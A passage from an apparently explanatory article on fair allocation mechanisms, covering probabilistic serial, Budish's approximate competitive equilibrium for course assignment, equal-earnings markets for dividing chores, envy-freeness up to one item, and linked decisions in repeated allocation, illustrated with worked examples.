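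Suppose that Ben ranks C above B, Cara ranks B first and A second, and Ana's ranking stays the same. Ana and Ben finish A after half an hour, and by then Cara has eaten half of B. Ana then joins Cara at B, Ben starts on C, and B runs out after 45 minutes. All three then share the rest of C. Ana ends up with a half chance of A and a quarter chance each of B and C. Ben has a half chance each of A and C, and Cara has a three-quarters chance of B and a quarter chance of C. Under random priority, Ana would have only a one-sixth chance of B, and Cara would have a five-sixths chance.

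Like the equal-budget market, probabilistic serial is envy-free, whereas random priority isn't always. Probabilistic serial and random priority become more alike as the number of copies of each item grows. But neither considers how strongly people prefer one item to another, so in the original example, where everyone ranks the slots the same way, both give each person a one-in-three chance of getting each slot.

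Garg and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the largest factor by which some other assignment could multiply everybody's expected utility at once. They prove that for probabilistic serial with $n$ people and $n$ items, this factor is never more than $\ln n + 1$, which is about 5.6 for 100 people and 7.9 for 1,000. Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the loss can grow in proportion to $\ln n$, so no bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

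The proof uses the fact that $n$ people eat $n$ items an hour, so the $t$-th item to run out must last at least $t/n$ of an hour. Until then, everyone eats something they like at least as much as that item, so someone who values it at $v$ gets at least $vt/n$. Probabilistic serial can fall far short only on items that run out early, and there are few of those. The possible losses add up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which is at most $\ln n + 1$.

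The factor is about 1.26 for Ana, Ben and Cara, so the worst case is a poor guide to a typical one. The factor also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. Adding 10 to every utility wouldn't change anyone's choice between lotteries, but it would reduce the factor to about 1.01. Total utility can fall much further than the factor indicates, by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

Garg and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that uses the reported utilities. It finds an envy-free assignment whose factor is at most about 1.44, no matter how many people take part. This looks like a good compromise if exact equilibrium prices are too hard to compute.

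### Envy before and after the draw

Equal budgets ensure that nobody envies another person's lottery, but someone may still envy another person's result. After the draw, the loser of the coin toss has C and envies the other two. When everybody ranks the slots the same way, every assignment leaves someone envious.

An efficient lottery, on the other hand, always produces an efficient assignment. If people could gain by swapping their slots after the draw, the organiser could have improved the lottery by building that swap into it. But a lottery can be inefficient even when every assignment it could produce is efficient. Every assignment that random priority could produce for Ana, Ben and Cara is efficient, since nobody can get a better slot without giving somebody else a worse one. Yet all three would have preferred the lotteries of the first equilibrium, and an organiser who checked only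 the final assignments would not see this.

When items can change hands, people can each get a share of time with them instead of entering a draw. Vazirani and Yannakakis discuss this use of the mechanism, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin had recommended for matching workers with employers. Ana and Ben could alternate between A and C on successive nights, but if they faced a one-off deadline, one of them would still be disappointed.

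### Adding constraints

Organisers often set rules for the assignment as a whole. Japan, for example, limits the number of medical residents in each region so that more doctors go to rural hospitals. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2019) handles such rules by putting a price on each constraint that several people share. The ordinary price of an item is then the price of one such constraint, the item's limited supply.

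A doctor who buys a chance of a city hospital pays for the hospital's scarce places and also for using up part of the city's quota. In general, participant $i$ pays

$$p_{ij} = \sum_c a^c_{ij}\, p_c$$

for a unit of item $j$, where $p_c$ is the price of constraint $c$ and $a^c_{ij}$ is how much of it the purchase uses up. A constraint that isn't binding has a price of zero. The limit of one item per person has no price, because it doesn't affect anyone else.

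Minimum quotas are harder to handle, because pricing them directly could produce negative prices. Echenique and colleagues restate them as maximums. For example, if there are 100 doctors and rural hospitals need at least 20, the other hospitals can take at most 80 between them. Putting a price on that limit makes posts at the other hospitals more expensive, which shifts demand towards rural posts. This works only if doctors prefer a rural post to no post.

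Under standard assumptions, at least one equilibrium is efficient among the assignments that the constraints allow. Every equilibrium is free of envy between people whom the constraints treat alike. A regional cap treats all doctors alike, so no doctor envies another. If a school has a quota for a particular group, members of that group may face different prices from other applicants, so envy between members and other applicants is possible.

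Constraints can also make the final draw impossible. Suppose three students need to pair up as roommates, and each has a one-half chance of living with each of the others. Every row and column in the table of these chances adds up to one, but any actual pairing leaves one student over. Echenique and colleagues avoid such tables by allowing only weighted averages of possible assignments. They find efficient equilibria for roommates even where no stable matching exists. In those cases, every possible pairing includes two students who would rather leave and live together.

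### When people don't maximise expected utility

Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that people judge a lottery by its expected utility. This implies that someone who prefers lottery X to lottery Y also prefers a coin toss between X and a third lottery Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. In experiments, including Maurice Allais's paradox, people have systematically violated this principle.

*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* proves that equilibrium prices still exist if preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity means that if two lotteries are each at least as good as a third, so is any mix of the two. The outcome is envy-free, and no other assignment is better for everyone, though another may be better for some people and no worse for the rest.

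In the paper's example, Ana and Ben rank A over B over C. Cara prefers B to A and A to C but is indifferent between B and C, so her preferences are inconsistent. In equilibrium she gets half of B and half of C, while Ana and Ben each get half of A and a quarter of each of the others. Cara would be equally happy with C for certain, which would let Ana and Ben share A and B. But she would envy them, because she prefers half of A and half of B to C. The paper proves that in this case no assignment is both efficient and envy-free.

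This problem disappears for a broad class of preferences if each person's ranking of the items themselves is consistent, which seems a mild requirement. Convexity may be more restrictive in practice. It excludes anyone who likes two slots equally but hates not knowing which one they will get, and some participants in a lottery are likely to feel that way.

The extension also lets the market run on rankings alone, by assuming that people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better item. With the rankings from the cake example, Ana and Ben each get a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C, and Cara gets B for certain. In simulations by Patrick Morawski, another assignment was better for everyone, by the same standard, than the one from probabilistic serial in more than a quarter of random cases with four people and in over 90% with seven. But when all three people rank the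 slots A, B, C, their rankings alone can't show that Cara is the one who would happily take B.

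## What happens when people want bundles of indivisible goods?

The lotteries for cluster slots worked because Ana, Ben and Cara each wanted exactly one slot. Students want four or five courses, and an AI agent may need a slot, a dataset and a software licence together. With bundles, as with the three roommates, chances that match the supply on average may be impossible to deliver. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) gives an example with two students and two dorm rooms, A and B, over four years. The first student has an even chance of spending all four years in A or all four in B. The second switches rooms every year, with an even chance of starting in A or B. On average, each room has one occupant every year, but whatever the draws, the two students will need the same room in two of the four years.

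An organiser could avoid this problem by selling whole items for tokens, but then there may be no prices that clear the market.

### Two diamonds and two rocks

The standard example comes from *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish 2008), the working paper version of his 2011 article of the same name. Two people, here Ana and Ben, divide four objects, and each can take at most two. Each person values a pair at the sum of their values for its two objects. They value the individual objects as follows.

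| | Big diamond | Small diamond | Pretty rock | Ugly rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 52 | 40 | 5 | 3 |

Both would rather have the big diamond alone than any pair without it, though for Ben it's fairly close, at 52 against 45. Suppose they have 100 tokens each. If the big diamond costs 100 or less, both try to buy it, but only one can have it. If it costs more, neither can buy it, and it stays unsold at a positive price. So no exact equilibrium exists with equal budgets.

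Now suppose Ana has 101 tokens and Ben has 100, and the objects cost 101, 60, 40 and 0, in the order of the table. Ana spends all her tokens on the big diamond and takes the ugly rock for free. Ben can't afford the big diamond, so he buys the small diamond and the pretty rock for exactly 100, and no objects are left over. Ben envies Ana, because he values her bundle at 55 and his own at 45. But he wouldn't envy her if the big diamond were removed from her bundle, because she would have only the ugly rock.

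The extra token decides who gets the big diamond, so the organiser should give it out at random.

Segal-Halevi's *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes* notes that when budgets are equal, a competitive equilibrium may not exist even with two people and a single item. He credits Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen's *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes* with one response, which is to look for exact equilibria across the whole range of possible budgets instead of requiring equal ones. Budish keeps budgets almost equal and lets the market clear imperfectly.

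### Budish's theorem

Suppose there are $N$ students and $M$ courses, and nobody can take more than $k$ courses. Course $j$ has $q_j$ seats and a price of $p_j$. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if student $i$ gets a seat in course $j$ and 0 otherwise. The mismatch in course $j$ is

$$z_j = \sum_i x_{ij} - q_j,$$

except that empty seats in a course with a price of zero don't count. The *clearing error* is $\alpha = \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}$, the ordinary straight-line distance between what students demand and what is available.

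In an *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, or A-CEEI, all budgets lie between 1 and $1+\beta$, and every student gets their favourite schedule among those they can afford. Budish proved that for any $\beta$ above zero, however small, there is an A-CEEI with

$$\alpha \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma M}, \quad \text{where } \sigma = \min(2k, M).$$

Preferences over schedules can be as complicated as students like. A student may want two courses only if they can have both, for example.

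In one semester, Harvard Business School offered 50 courses, and each student took five. So $\sigma$ is 10, and the bound is half the square root of 500, or about 11.2. That allows an error of 11 seats in one course, or 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats in total. The bound would be the same with ten times as many students.

The bound is a distance, so the number of misplaced seats can be larger than 11. For example, an error of two seats in half the courses and one seat in the other half also gives a distance of 11.2, but it adds up to 75 seats, which is still under 2% of the total. In practice the error may be much smaller. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, found prices with no clearing error on real course data.

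The theorem's bound is weak for small markets. With four objects and two per person, the bound is 2, which is also the clearing error if nobody buys anything. The bound is also weak if people want many units of the same good at once. If there is one kind of chip and every AI agent needs a block of 1,000 chips or none, the general version of the formula allows an error of 500 chips.

No smaller bound holds for all markets. Budish describes four courses with two seats each and four students with slightly different budgets. Each student wants a different set of three courses and would otherwise take only the fourth. At the critical prices, a tiny price change can switch any student between those two options, and every combination of their choices puts demand at a distance of exactly 2 from supply, which is the bound. He says these preferences seem unrealistic.

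### Why the error doesn't grow with the number of students

Hylland and Zeckhauser's existence proof for lotteries applied Kakutani's theorem to a rule that adjusts prices in response to excess demand. The theorem doesn't apply directly here, because a small change in price can cause an abrupt change in demand for whole seats.

Unequal budgets make the jumps in demand smaller. If every student has 1,000 tokens and the price of a popular schedule rises from 999 to 1,001, all the students who chose it may drop it at once. If their budgets are 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, only the student with 1,000 has to drop it. A single student can drop at most $k$ courses and add $k$ others, which moves total demand by a distance of at most $\sqrt{\sigma}$.

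Changing the price of one course changes the cost of many schedules, so several students can still reach their limits at the same prices. Budish adjusts budgets slightly, separately for each student and schedule, so that at most $M$ of these limits coincide.

He then smooths out the remaining jumps by allowing averages of the demands at nearby prices. Kakutani's theorem applies to the smoothed rule, so at some prices such an average clears the market exactly.

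Students can't take an average of two schedules, so the last step is to assign one schedule to each student who is on the edge between two. There are at most $M$ of these students, and everyone else's choice is already fixed. In the worst case, the possible totals are the corners of an $M$-dimensional cube with sides of length $\sqrt{\sigma}$, and perfect clearing is at the centre. The distance from the centre to a corner is half the diagonal, or $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma M}$. This distance doesn't grow as more students join the market, because the cube still has $M$ dimensions.

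### Envy up to one good, and the maximin share

An allocation is *envy-free up to one good*, or EF1, if, whenever one person envies another's bundle, removing some single item from that bundle would end the envy. Budish proved that an A-CEEI is EF1 if $\beta$ is less than $1/(k-1)$. For students who take five courses, the guarantee holds if the largest budget is less than 25% above the smallest.

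To see why, suppose Ana has five courses, and Ben would still envy her after she lost any one of them. Then each of the five reduced schedules must cost more than Ben's budget, or he would have bought it. Each of Ana's courses appears in four of these schedules, so their costs add up to four times the cost of her full schedule. That total is more than five times Ben's budget, so Ana's budget must be more than 25% larger than his.

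Budish's other standard is the *maximin share*, which is the most a person can guarantee herself if she divides the objects into as many bundles as there are people and everyone else picks before her. Ana does best by putting the ugly rock with the big diamond, so that the worst she can end up with is the small diamond and the pretty rock. Her maximin share is therefore 28, and by the same reasoning Ben's is 45.

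An exact equilibrium from equal budgets would guarantee everyone their maximin share. If Ana couldn't afford any of the $N$ bundles in her division, together they would cost more than $N$ budgets, but the entire supply can't cost more than everyone's budgets combined. In an A-CEEI, budgets differ a little and the supply may cost slightly more than the combined budgets. Budish shows that if both gaps are small enough, each person can still afford at least one bundle from a division into $N+1$ bundles. So A-CEEI guarantees each person the maximin share they would have if there were one more person.

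One more bundle hardly matters with 900 students, but it matters a lot with two people. If Ana had to make three bundles, the worst would be the two rocks, worth 5 to her. Budish's stronger result, which applies when the supply costs no more than all the budgets combined, guarantees Ana and Ben a diamond each.

Both standards require little when one item is worth more than everything else combined. If two people divided a diamond and a rock, the person with the rock would have their full maximin share, and their envy would disappear if we removed the diamond.

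### Dictatorships, drafts and the Nash product

In a *serial dictatorship*, the first person takes their whole bundle before the second person chooses anything, so whoever goes first takes both diamonds. The mechanism is still efficient, and nobody can gain by lying. Several theorems by Szilvia Pápai and others show that, under some further conditions, it is essentially the only kind of mechanism with both properties.

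A serial dictatorship is also a token market with very unequal budgets. If Ana has 300 tokens and Ben has 100, the market clears with diamonds at 150 each and rocks at 50 each, and Ana buys both diamonds. When people can take two items, the EF1 guarantee requires the larger budget to be less than twice the smaller.

Kornbluth and Kushnir (2026), in *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets*, compared the two approaches in simulations, using the preferences of 6,023 students estimated from one university's enrolment records. They tested a version of A-CEEI with course priorities against a serial dictatorship in which courses reserve seats for some groups. Under A-CEEI, about 500 fewer students envied someone with the same or lower priority. About half the students had different schedules under the various mechanisms in the study. Of these, 38% preferred A-CEEI and 27% preferred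 the dictatorship. A-CEEI's advantage in fairness is clear and its gain in satisfaction is modest, but both results depend on estimated preferences.

In a *draft*, people take turns picking one item at a time. If a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, a draft satisfies EF1, because someone who picks later is never more than one pick behind. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) lists the course draft used at Harvard Business School as failing EF1 when people can have any preferences over bundles. The draft uses only people's rankings of single courses, so it can't account for two courses that are useful only together.

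Budish used surveys of Harvard students' true preferences to compare A-CEEI with the draft as students actually played it. For any given level of satisfaction, at least as many students reached it under A-CEEI as under the draft. A draft in which everyone picked honestly would have done slightly better, but students had reasons not to.

A mechanism can also maximise the product of everyone's utilities, as the Eisenberg–Gale program does for divisible goods. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that for indivisible goods with additive values, this *maximum Nash welfare* allocation is efficient and EF1. It also comes reasonably close to giving everyone their maximin share, and it never over-assigns an item. Like A-CEEI, it is hard to compute.

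| Method | Ana gets | Ben gets | Values (Ana, Ben) | EF1? | Both get their maximin share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship, Ana first | both diamonds | both rocks | 95, 8 | no | no |
| Draft, Ana first in both rounds | big diamond, pretty rock | small diamond, ugly rock | 73, 43 | yes | no |
| Draft, order reversed in round two | big diamond, ugly rock | small diamond, pretty rock | 72, 45 | yes | yes |
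| A-CEEI, Ana has 101 tokens | big diamond, ugly rock | small diamond, pretty rock | 72, 45 | yes | yes |
| Maximum Nash welfare | big diamond, ugly rock | small diamond, pretty rock | 72, 45 | yes | yes |

The last three methods give the same result here, but for different reasons. Under A-CEEI, Ben would get the big diamond if he drew the extra token. Maximising the product always gives it to Ana, because she cares more than Ben about which diamond she gets, relative to the total value of all four objects. Maximising the product uses more information about preferences, but Ben may not like that it never gives him a chance at the big diamond.

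Equal budgets don't help if the organiser allocates the wrong bundles. In 2008, Budish listed Berkeley, Columbia and Yale among the universities that gave students equal budgets of bidding points. In the most common system, the highest bidders for each course got the seats. Suppose Ana bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 for four courses, and the lowest winning bids are 900, 250, 100 and 75. She loses all four, even though her 1,000 points would have exactly covered the first and third. The system treats her unspent points as if they were money, although they are worthless to her.

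### What random budgets do to fairness

After the draw, nobody envies a person with a smaller budget because, as Budish and colleagues point out, they could have bought that person's schedule themselves. Any remaining envy is towards people who drew larger budgets.

Before the draw, Ana and Ben have the same chance of the extra token, so in the diamonds example neither would prefer the other's lottery. But A-CEEI doesn't always prevent envy before the draw. If each person wants only one item, someone with even a slightly larger budget chooses first, and Budish shows that A-CEEI then gives the same results as random priority. In the cake example, random priority gave Ana a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/6 chance of B, while Cara had a 5/6 chance of B. If Ana values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, her lottery is worth 0.65 to her and Cara's is worth 0.75, so she envies Cara.

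Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the fact that A-CEEI sets new prices for every draw of budgets. Their alternative, *competitive equilibrium from random incomes*, uses the same prices for all of them:

1. Everyone gets the same lottery over budgets, such as an even chance of 100 or 101 tokens.
2. For any list of prices, the organiser works out what each person would buy at each possible budget, and takes the average.
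3. The organiser finds prices at which average demand matches supply. These always exist if budgets vary continuously.
4. The organiser draws everyone's budgets together, so that the purchases fit the supply as closely as possible.

The diamonds example works this way. The prices of 101, 60, 40 and 0 are right whoever gets the extra token, and the organiser only has to ensure that exactly one person gets it. Since Ana and Ben face the same prices and the same lottery over budgets, neither can envy the other's prospects. If the possible budgets are also close together, the allocation after the draw is EF1.

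The main drawback is that some courses may be overfilled, by at most $k-1$ seats each. For Harvard's 50 courses, that is four seats per course, out of an average of 90, and an organiser could hold those seats back. Budish's bound allows a larger error in any one course but a smaller total error, since four extra seats in every course would come to 200. The mechanism also uses only people's rankings of bundles, so in the original slots example it would miss the gains from the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, just as probabilistic serial does.

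If the organiser knows people's utilities and cares only about fairness before the draw, a better lottery may exist. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova prove that there is always a lottery over complete allocations that is efficient and envy-free in expected utility. They support this lottery with prices that differ from person to person. For the diamonds, one such lottery has an 80% chance of giving Ana the big diamond and the ugly rock and Ben the other two objects, and a 20% chance of giving Ben both diamonds and Ana both rocks. Ana's expected value is 58.6 and Ben's is 54.4, compared with 50 each when they draw lots for the extra token.

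But one time in five, Ana gets two rocks while Ben gets both diamonds. Budish argues that administrators are likely to judge a mechanism by its actual results, so they may be reluctant to adopt one that is fair only before the draw.

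## How are chores and other burdens divided?

Groups also have to divide things that nobody wants, which economists call *chores* or *bads*. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) lists housework, teaching loads, cuts within a firm and noxious facilities that some city has to accept. An equal-budget market can divide chores if participants have to earn tokens instead of spending them.

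### Everyone must earn one token

Suppose the cluster that Ana and Ben use comes with two chores, labelling data and answering support questions, and they can split each by the hour. Doing all the labelling would give Ana 1 unit of unpleasantness, and doing all the support would give her 3. For Ben, the numbers are reversed.

The organiser posts a wage for each chore, and each participant must earn one token in the least unpleasant way. If all of chore $j$ would cost participant $i$ an amount $c_{ij}$, and its wage is $p_j$, then $i$ chooses shares $x_{ij}$ to minimise

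$$\sum_j c_{ij} x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j x_{ij} \ge 1.$$

Wages are in equilibrium when the shares of each chore add up to one. *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (2026) notes that these wages add up to the total everyone has to earn, here 2 tokens. Each wage must also be positive, because nobody would do an unpaid chore.

If both chores pay 1 token, Ana does all the labelling and Ben does all the support, and each bears a burden of 1. The earlier proofs that the market is efficient and envy-free also work for chores, with earnings in place of spending. The guarantee that nobody does worse than under an equal split holds too.

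Equilibrium wages always exist if everyone can do every chore. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (2020) explains why they may not exist otherwise. Suppose Ana and Ben must each earn 1 token, but Ana isn't allowed to see support questions, and Ben finds support twice as unpleasant as labelling. Ben has to do all the support, and he will only do it if it pays at least twice as much as labelling. Labelling must pay at least 1 token, because Ana has no other way to earn hers. Support must then pay at least 2, so Ben would earn too much. Equilibrium wages would exist if Ben had to earn twice as much as Ana, but then their duties would be unequal.

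### Three equilibria from the same costs

In the original example, where both can do everything, suppose labelling pays 0.5 tokens and support pays 1.5. Ben earns his token by doing two-thirds of the support. Ana earns half a token by doing all the labelling and the other half by doing the remaining third of the support. She is willing to do both because each chore costs her 2 per token at these wages. The market clears again, but Ana's cost is 2 and Ben's is 2/3. Swapping the two wages reverses their roles and costs.

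| Wages (labelling, support) | Ana does | Ben does | Own cost (Ana, Ben) | Cost of the other's bundle (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | all labelling | all support | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | all labelling, 1/3 of support | 2/3 of support | 2, 2/3 | 2, 10/3 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2/3 of labelling | 1/3 of labelling, all support | 2/3, 2 | 10/3, 2 |

All three equilibria are efficient and envy-free, so giving people equal duties doesn't determine who bears more. In the second equilibrium, Ana does no better than under an equal split, and Ben gets the whole gain from specialising. If the numbers were values for two goods instead of burdens from two chores, only prices of 1 and 1 would clear the market.

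Larger groups can have many more equilibria. One of a family of examples from Bogomolnaia and colleagues has six people and five chores. Five of the people each have a different favourite chore, which is a burden of 1 to them, while any other chore is a burden of 3. The sixth finds every chore equally unpleasant, with a burden of 1. He can earn his token by doing half of one person's chore, a sixth of each of the five chores, or a share of the chores of any group in between. There are 31 groups he could help, and each gives an equilibrium. His total burden ranges from 1/2 to 5/6.

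### Why a chore is not a good with a minus sign

We could treat chores as goods by selling exemptions from them, since doing a third of the support is the same as being exempt from the other two-thirds. As Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out, this differs from the ordinary goods problem because nobody can use more than one full exemption from a chore.

This limit makes the second equilibrium possible. Earning one of the 2 tokens on offer is equivalent to spending the other on exemptions. An exemption from labelling costs only 0.5 tokens. Ben hates labelling, so in a goods market he would spend his whole token on two of these exemptions, which would push up their price. Here he can use only one, so he spends the other half-token on a third of an exemption from support, and the price of labelling exemptions stays low.

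Adjusting wages by trial and error can also go wrong. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) explains that raising the wage of a chore that is short of workers can make the shortage worse, because people then need to do less of it to reach their target. If support pays slightly more than 1 token, Ben does slightly less than all of it. An organiser who responds by raising the support wage, and lowering the labelling wage to match, moves further from the equal division. This continues until support pays 1.5 tokens and Ana starts doing some of it. So in this example, the most natural wage-setting software would settle on an unequal outcome unless it happened to start at equal wages.

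### Which equilibrium should the organiser choose?

For goods, the equal-budget outcome maximises the product of utilities. For chores, Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the equilibria are the *critical points* of the product of costs among efficient divisions in which everyone bears some cost. Critical points include local peaks and low points. Simply minimising the product doesn't work, because it is zero if Ana does all the chores and Ben does none.

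To see this, let Ana do all the labelling and a share $s$ of the support. The product of their costs is

$$(1+3s)(1-s).$$

It starts at 1 when $s=0$, rises to a peak of 4/3 when $s=1/3$, and falls to zero when Ana does everything. The same happens in the other direction if Ben takes on some of the labelling. The equal division is therefore a local minimum, and the two unequal equilibria are peaks.

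Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with the largest product, though they don't offer a fairness argument for it. That would select one of the two unequal outcomes here. For two people, they also suggest the median equilibrium, which would select the equal outcome. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, 2019) also suggests taking the most egalitarian equilibrium or letting the participants vote, though Ana and Ben would presumably each vote for the equilibrium that favours them. The paper also shows how to list all the equilibrium outcomes, which is practical when there are few people or few chores.

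The median looks like the best of these for Ana and Ben, but a small change in preferences can make it jump. Suppose Ana gradually comes to mind support less, so that its burden on her falls from 3 towards 1. The median equilibrium stays at wages of 1 and 1, and Ben's burden stays at 1. Once Ana minds support less than labelling, she would choose support at those wages, so that equilibrium disappears. In the only one left, Ben does all the support and a third of the labelling. His burden doubles to 2, although his preferences haven't changed and Ana's have barely changed.

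Choosing the outcome differently does not avoid such jumps in general. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with at least four people and at least two chores, no rule that always selects a single outcome can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. A rule is continuous if small changes in how burdensome people report the chores to be cause only small changes in the burden each person bears. This matters for AI agents because their estimates of how burdensome their users find each chore will contain small errors.

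Bogomolnaia and colleagues conclude that the *egalitarian rule* is more practical for chores. It rescales each person's burdens so that doing all the chores counts as 1, then picks the efficient division that gives everyone the same rescaled burden. Ana and Ben would each do their preferred chore. The rule is continuous, and it makes everyone better off than an equal split whenever that split is inefficient. With four or more people, however, it must sometimes leave someone envious. That drawback seems acceptable if the organiser reruns the division every week with fresh estimates.

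Removing a chore can also leave someone worse off. If the labelling is automated and only support is left, an equal split is the only division that leaves neither person worse off than an equal split would. Ana's burden then rises from 1 to 1.5 because her easy chore has gone, so she has a reason to oppose the automation even though it reduces the total amount of work. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that this problem arises in some cases under every efficient rule that selects a single outcome and guarantees everyone an outcome at least as good as an equal split. The equal-budget market never has this problem for goods with additive utilities.

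### Pools that mix goods and chores

A pool can contain both goods and burdens, as when business partners split up and divide their assets and debts. Suppose Ana and Ben also have some compute to divide, and all of it would be worth 4 to either of them. Each starts with one token, earns another from their preferred chore, and pays 2 tokens for half the compute. Each gains 2 from the compute and loses 1 from the chore.

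If the compute were worth only 1 to each of them, no division could leave both better off than having no pool. Each would then have to earn one token more than it spends, as in a market with only chores. Each would earn 2 tokens from a chore it values at −1 and spend one of them on compute it values at 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If some division would benefit everyone who could gain from the pool and hurt nobody else, participants get a positive budget, and the market again maximises the product of gains. Each person's utility is then the same in every equilibrium. If the burdens outweigh the benefits, everyone has to earn, everyone ends up worse off than with no pool, and there may be several equilibria. In the borderline case, everyone breaks even. An organiser who can add enough goods to the pool can therefore avoid having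 to choose an equilibrium.

### Chores that people can't split

Suppose Ana and Ben also have to cover one night on call, which would be a burden of 4 for either of them, and each chore must now go entirely to one person. If Ana does the labelling and the night on call, her total burden is 5, while Ben's support work would be a burden of only 3 for her. She envies him, but she wouldn't if she could drop the night on call. A division of chores is *envy-free up to one chore* if anyone who envies another person would stop envying them once some single chore was removed from their own bundle.

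*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proved that an efficient allocation with this property always exists if the burden of a set of chores is the sum of the burdens of each chore. For goods, maximising the product of utilities produces such an allocation, but nobody knows of a similar formula for chores. Before Mahara, researchers had solved only special cases, such as groups of three.

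His proof starts by giving each person a weight and assigning every chore to someone for whom its weighted cost is lowest. That lowest weighted cost acts as the chore's wage. Several allocations may tie. A fixed-point argument finds weights at which each person, in at least one of the tied allocations, has a bundle whose total wage is no higher than anyone else's. These may be different allocations for different people, so an algorithm then searches the ties for a single allocation that works for everybody. (Mahara first adjusts the costs slightly to make sure that there is one.)

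Mahara also proves the result for *fractional efficiency*, which requires that no other division, even one that splits chores, would be better for someone and worse for no one. In the example, Ana could take the night on call and Ben both other chores, a burden of 4 each. Neither would envy the other, and no other assignment of whole chores would be better for one and no worse for the other. But the assignment is not fractionally efficient, because each would bear 3 if they did their preferred chore and half the night. If they tossed a coin for the night instead, each would still bear 3 on average, though the loser would bear 5 and the winner 1.

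A stricter standard, *envy-free up to any chore*, requires that a person's envy would end if they dropped any one of their chores, even the easiest. Giving Ana the labelling and the night fails this test, because dropping the labelling still leaves her with 4. Garg, Murhekar and Qin (2022), in *New Algorithms for the Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, showed that this standard can conflict with fractional efficiency even for two people, as it does here. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) shows that sometimes no allocation meets the standard. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (2026) therefore aims for an approximate version, using a market that caps how much people can earn in total from each chore.

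Mahara's guarantee assumes that the burden of doing several chores is the sum of their separate burdens. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) gives a two-person example in which the guarantee fails because doing two chores together is less of a burden than doing them separately. That seems common in real work, where a single round of preparation is often enough for two related jobs.

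For mixtures of indivisible goods and chores, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (2026) reports that an allocation that is envy-free up to one item always exists, but that nobody knows whether an efficient one always does. Mahara's method is unlikely to settle this without changes, because *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) finds mixed cases where no allocation that is envy-free up to one item is fractionally efficient, even after small changes to people's values. In those cases, one that is efficient in the ordinary sense does exist.

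### When someone chooses how much work to buy

In all these examples, the amount of work is fixed. Tomašev and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which one robot asks another to do a nearby task and pays for its time and energy. The second robot can refuse, and neither robot has to earn anything.

Chaudhury and colleagues combine the two ideas. Users buy tasks with a token budget, each worker must earn a set number of tokens, and prices adjust until the work users want equals the work workers offer. In one example, two users each prefer a different task, and a third task is half as useful to both. One worker is suited to the two preferred tasks and the other only to the third. If all three tasks cost 1 token per unit, nobody buys the third. If its price drops to half a token, each user buys one unit of it and half a unit of their preferred task. The second worker then does two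 units of work to earn one token, twice as much as the first.

These markets behave much better than markets with only chores. When a task is short of workers, raising its price attracts workers and makes users want less of it, and both effects reduce the shortage. With linear preferences, the equilibrium prices form one connected, convex set, and Chaudhury and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding them. No such algorithm was known for exact equilibria with chores alone. If all budgets and earning targets are equal, no user envies another user and no worker envies another worker. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest using these markets in disaster relief, where labourers divide up tasks for several charities. But the advantage depends on users being willing to do without some of the work, and Ana and Ben can't leave a third of the support questions unanswered just because the wage has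 gone up.

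## What changes when resources are allocated again and again?

Each market described so far runs once, and its tokens are worthless when it closes. If the same resource comes up every day and tokens keep their value overnight, someone who lets others have it today can bid more tomorrow.

### Saving for urgent days

Suppose Ana and Ben share a cluster with one slot a day. Each day's slot is worth either 3 or 1 to each of them, with equal chances, independently of the other person and of other days. If they take turns, each gets half the slots at an average value of 2, or 1 a day. If the slot always goes to whoever values it more, it is worth 3 to the person who gets it three-quarters of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 2.5 a day, or 1.25 each.

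The organiser can't achieve this just by asking, because both would say every day was urgent. A separate market each day doesn't help either. With one good and equal budgets, both bid everything they have and the organiser tosses a coin, so each gets 1 a day again.

Suppose instead that each person may claim urgency on only half the days, and a coin toss decides who gets the resource if both claim or neither does. If Ana claims urgency on an ordinary day, she now has one fewer claim for urgent days. If both claim honestly, each gets 1.25. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many decisions in this way removes most of the gain from lying.

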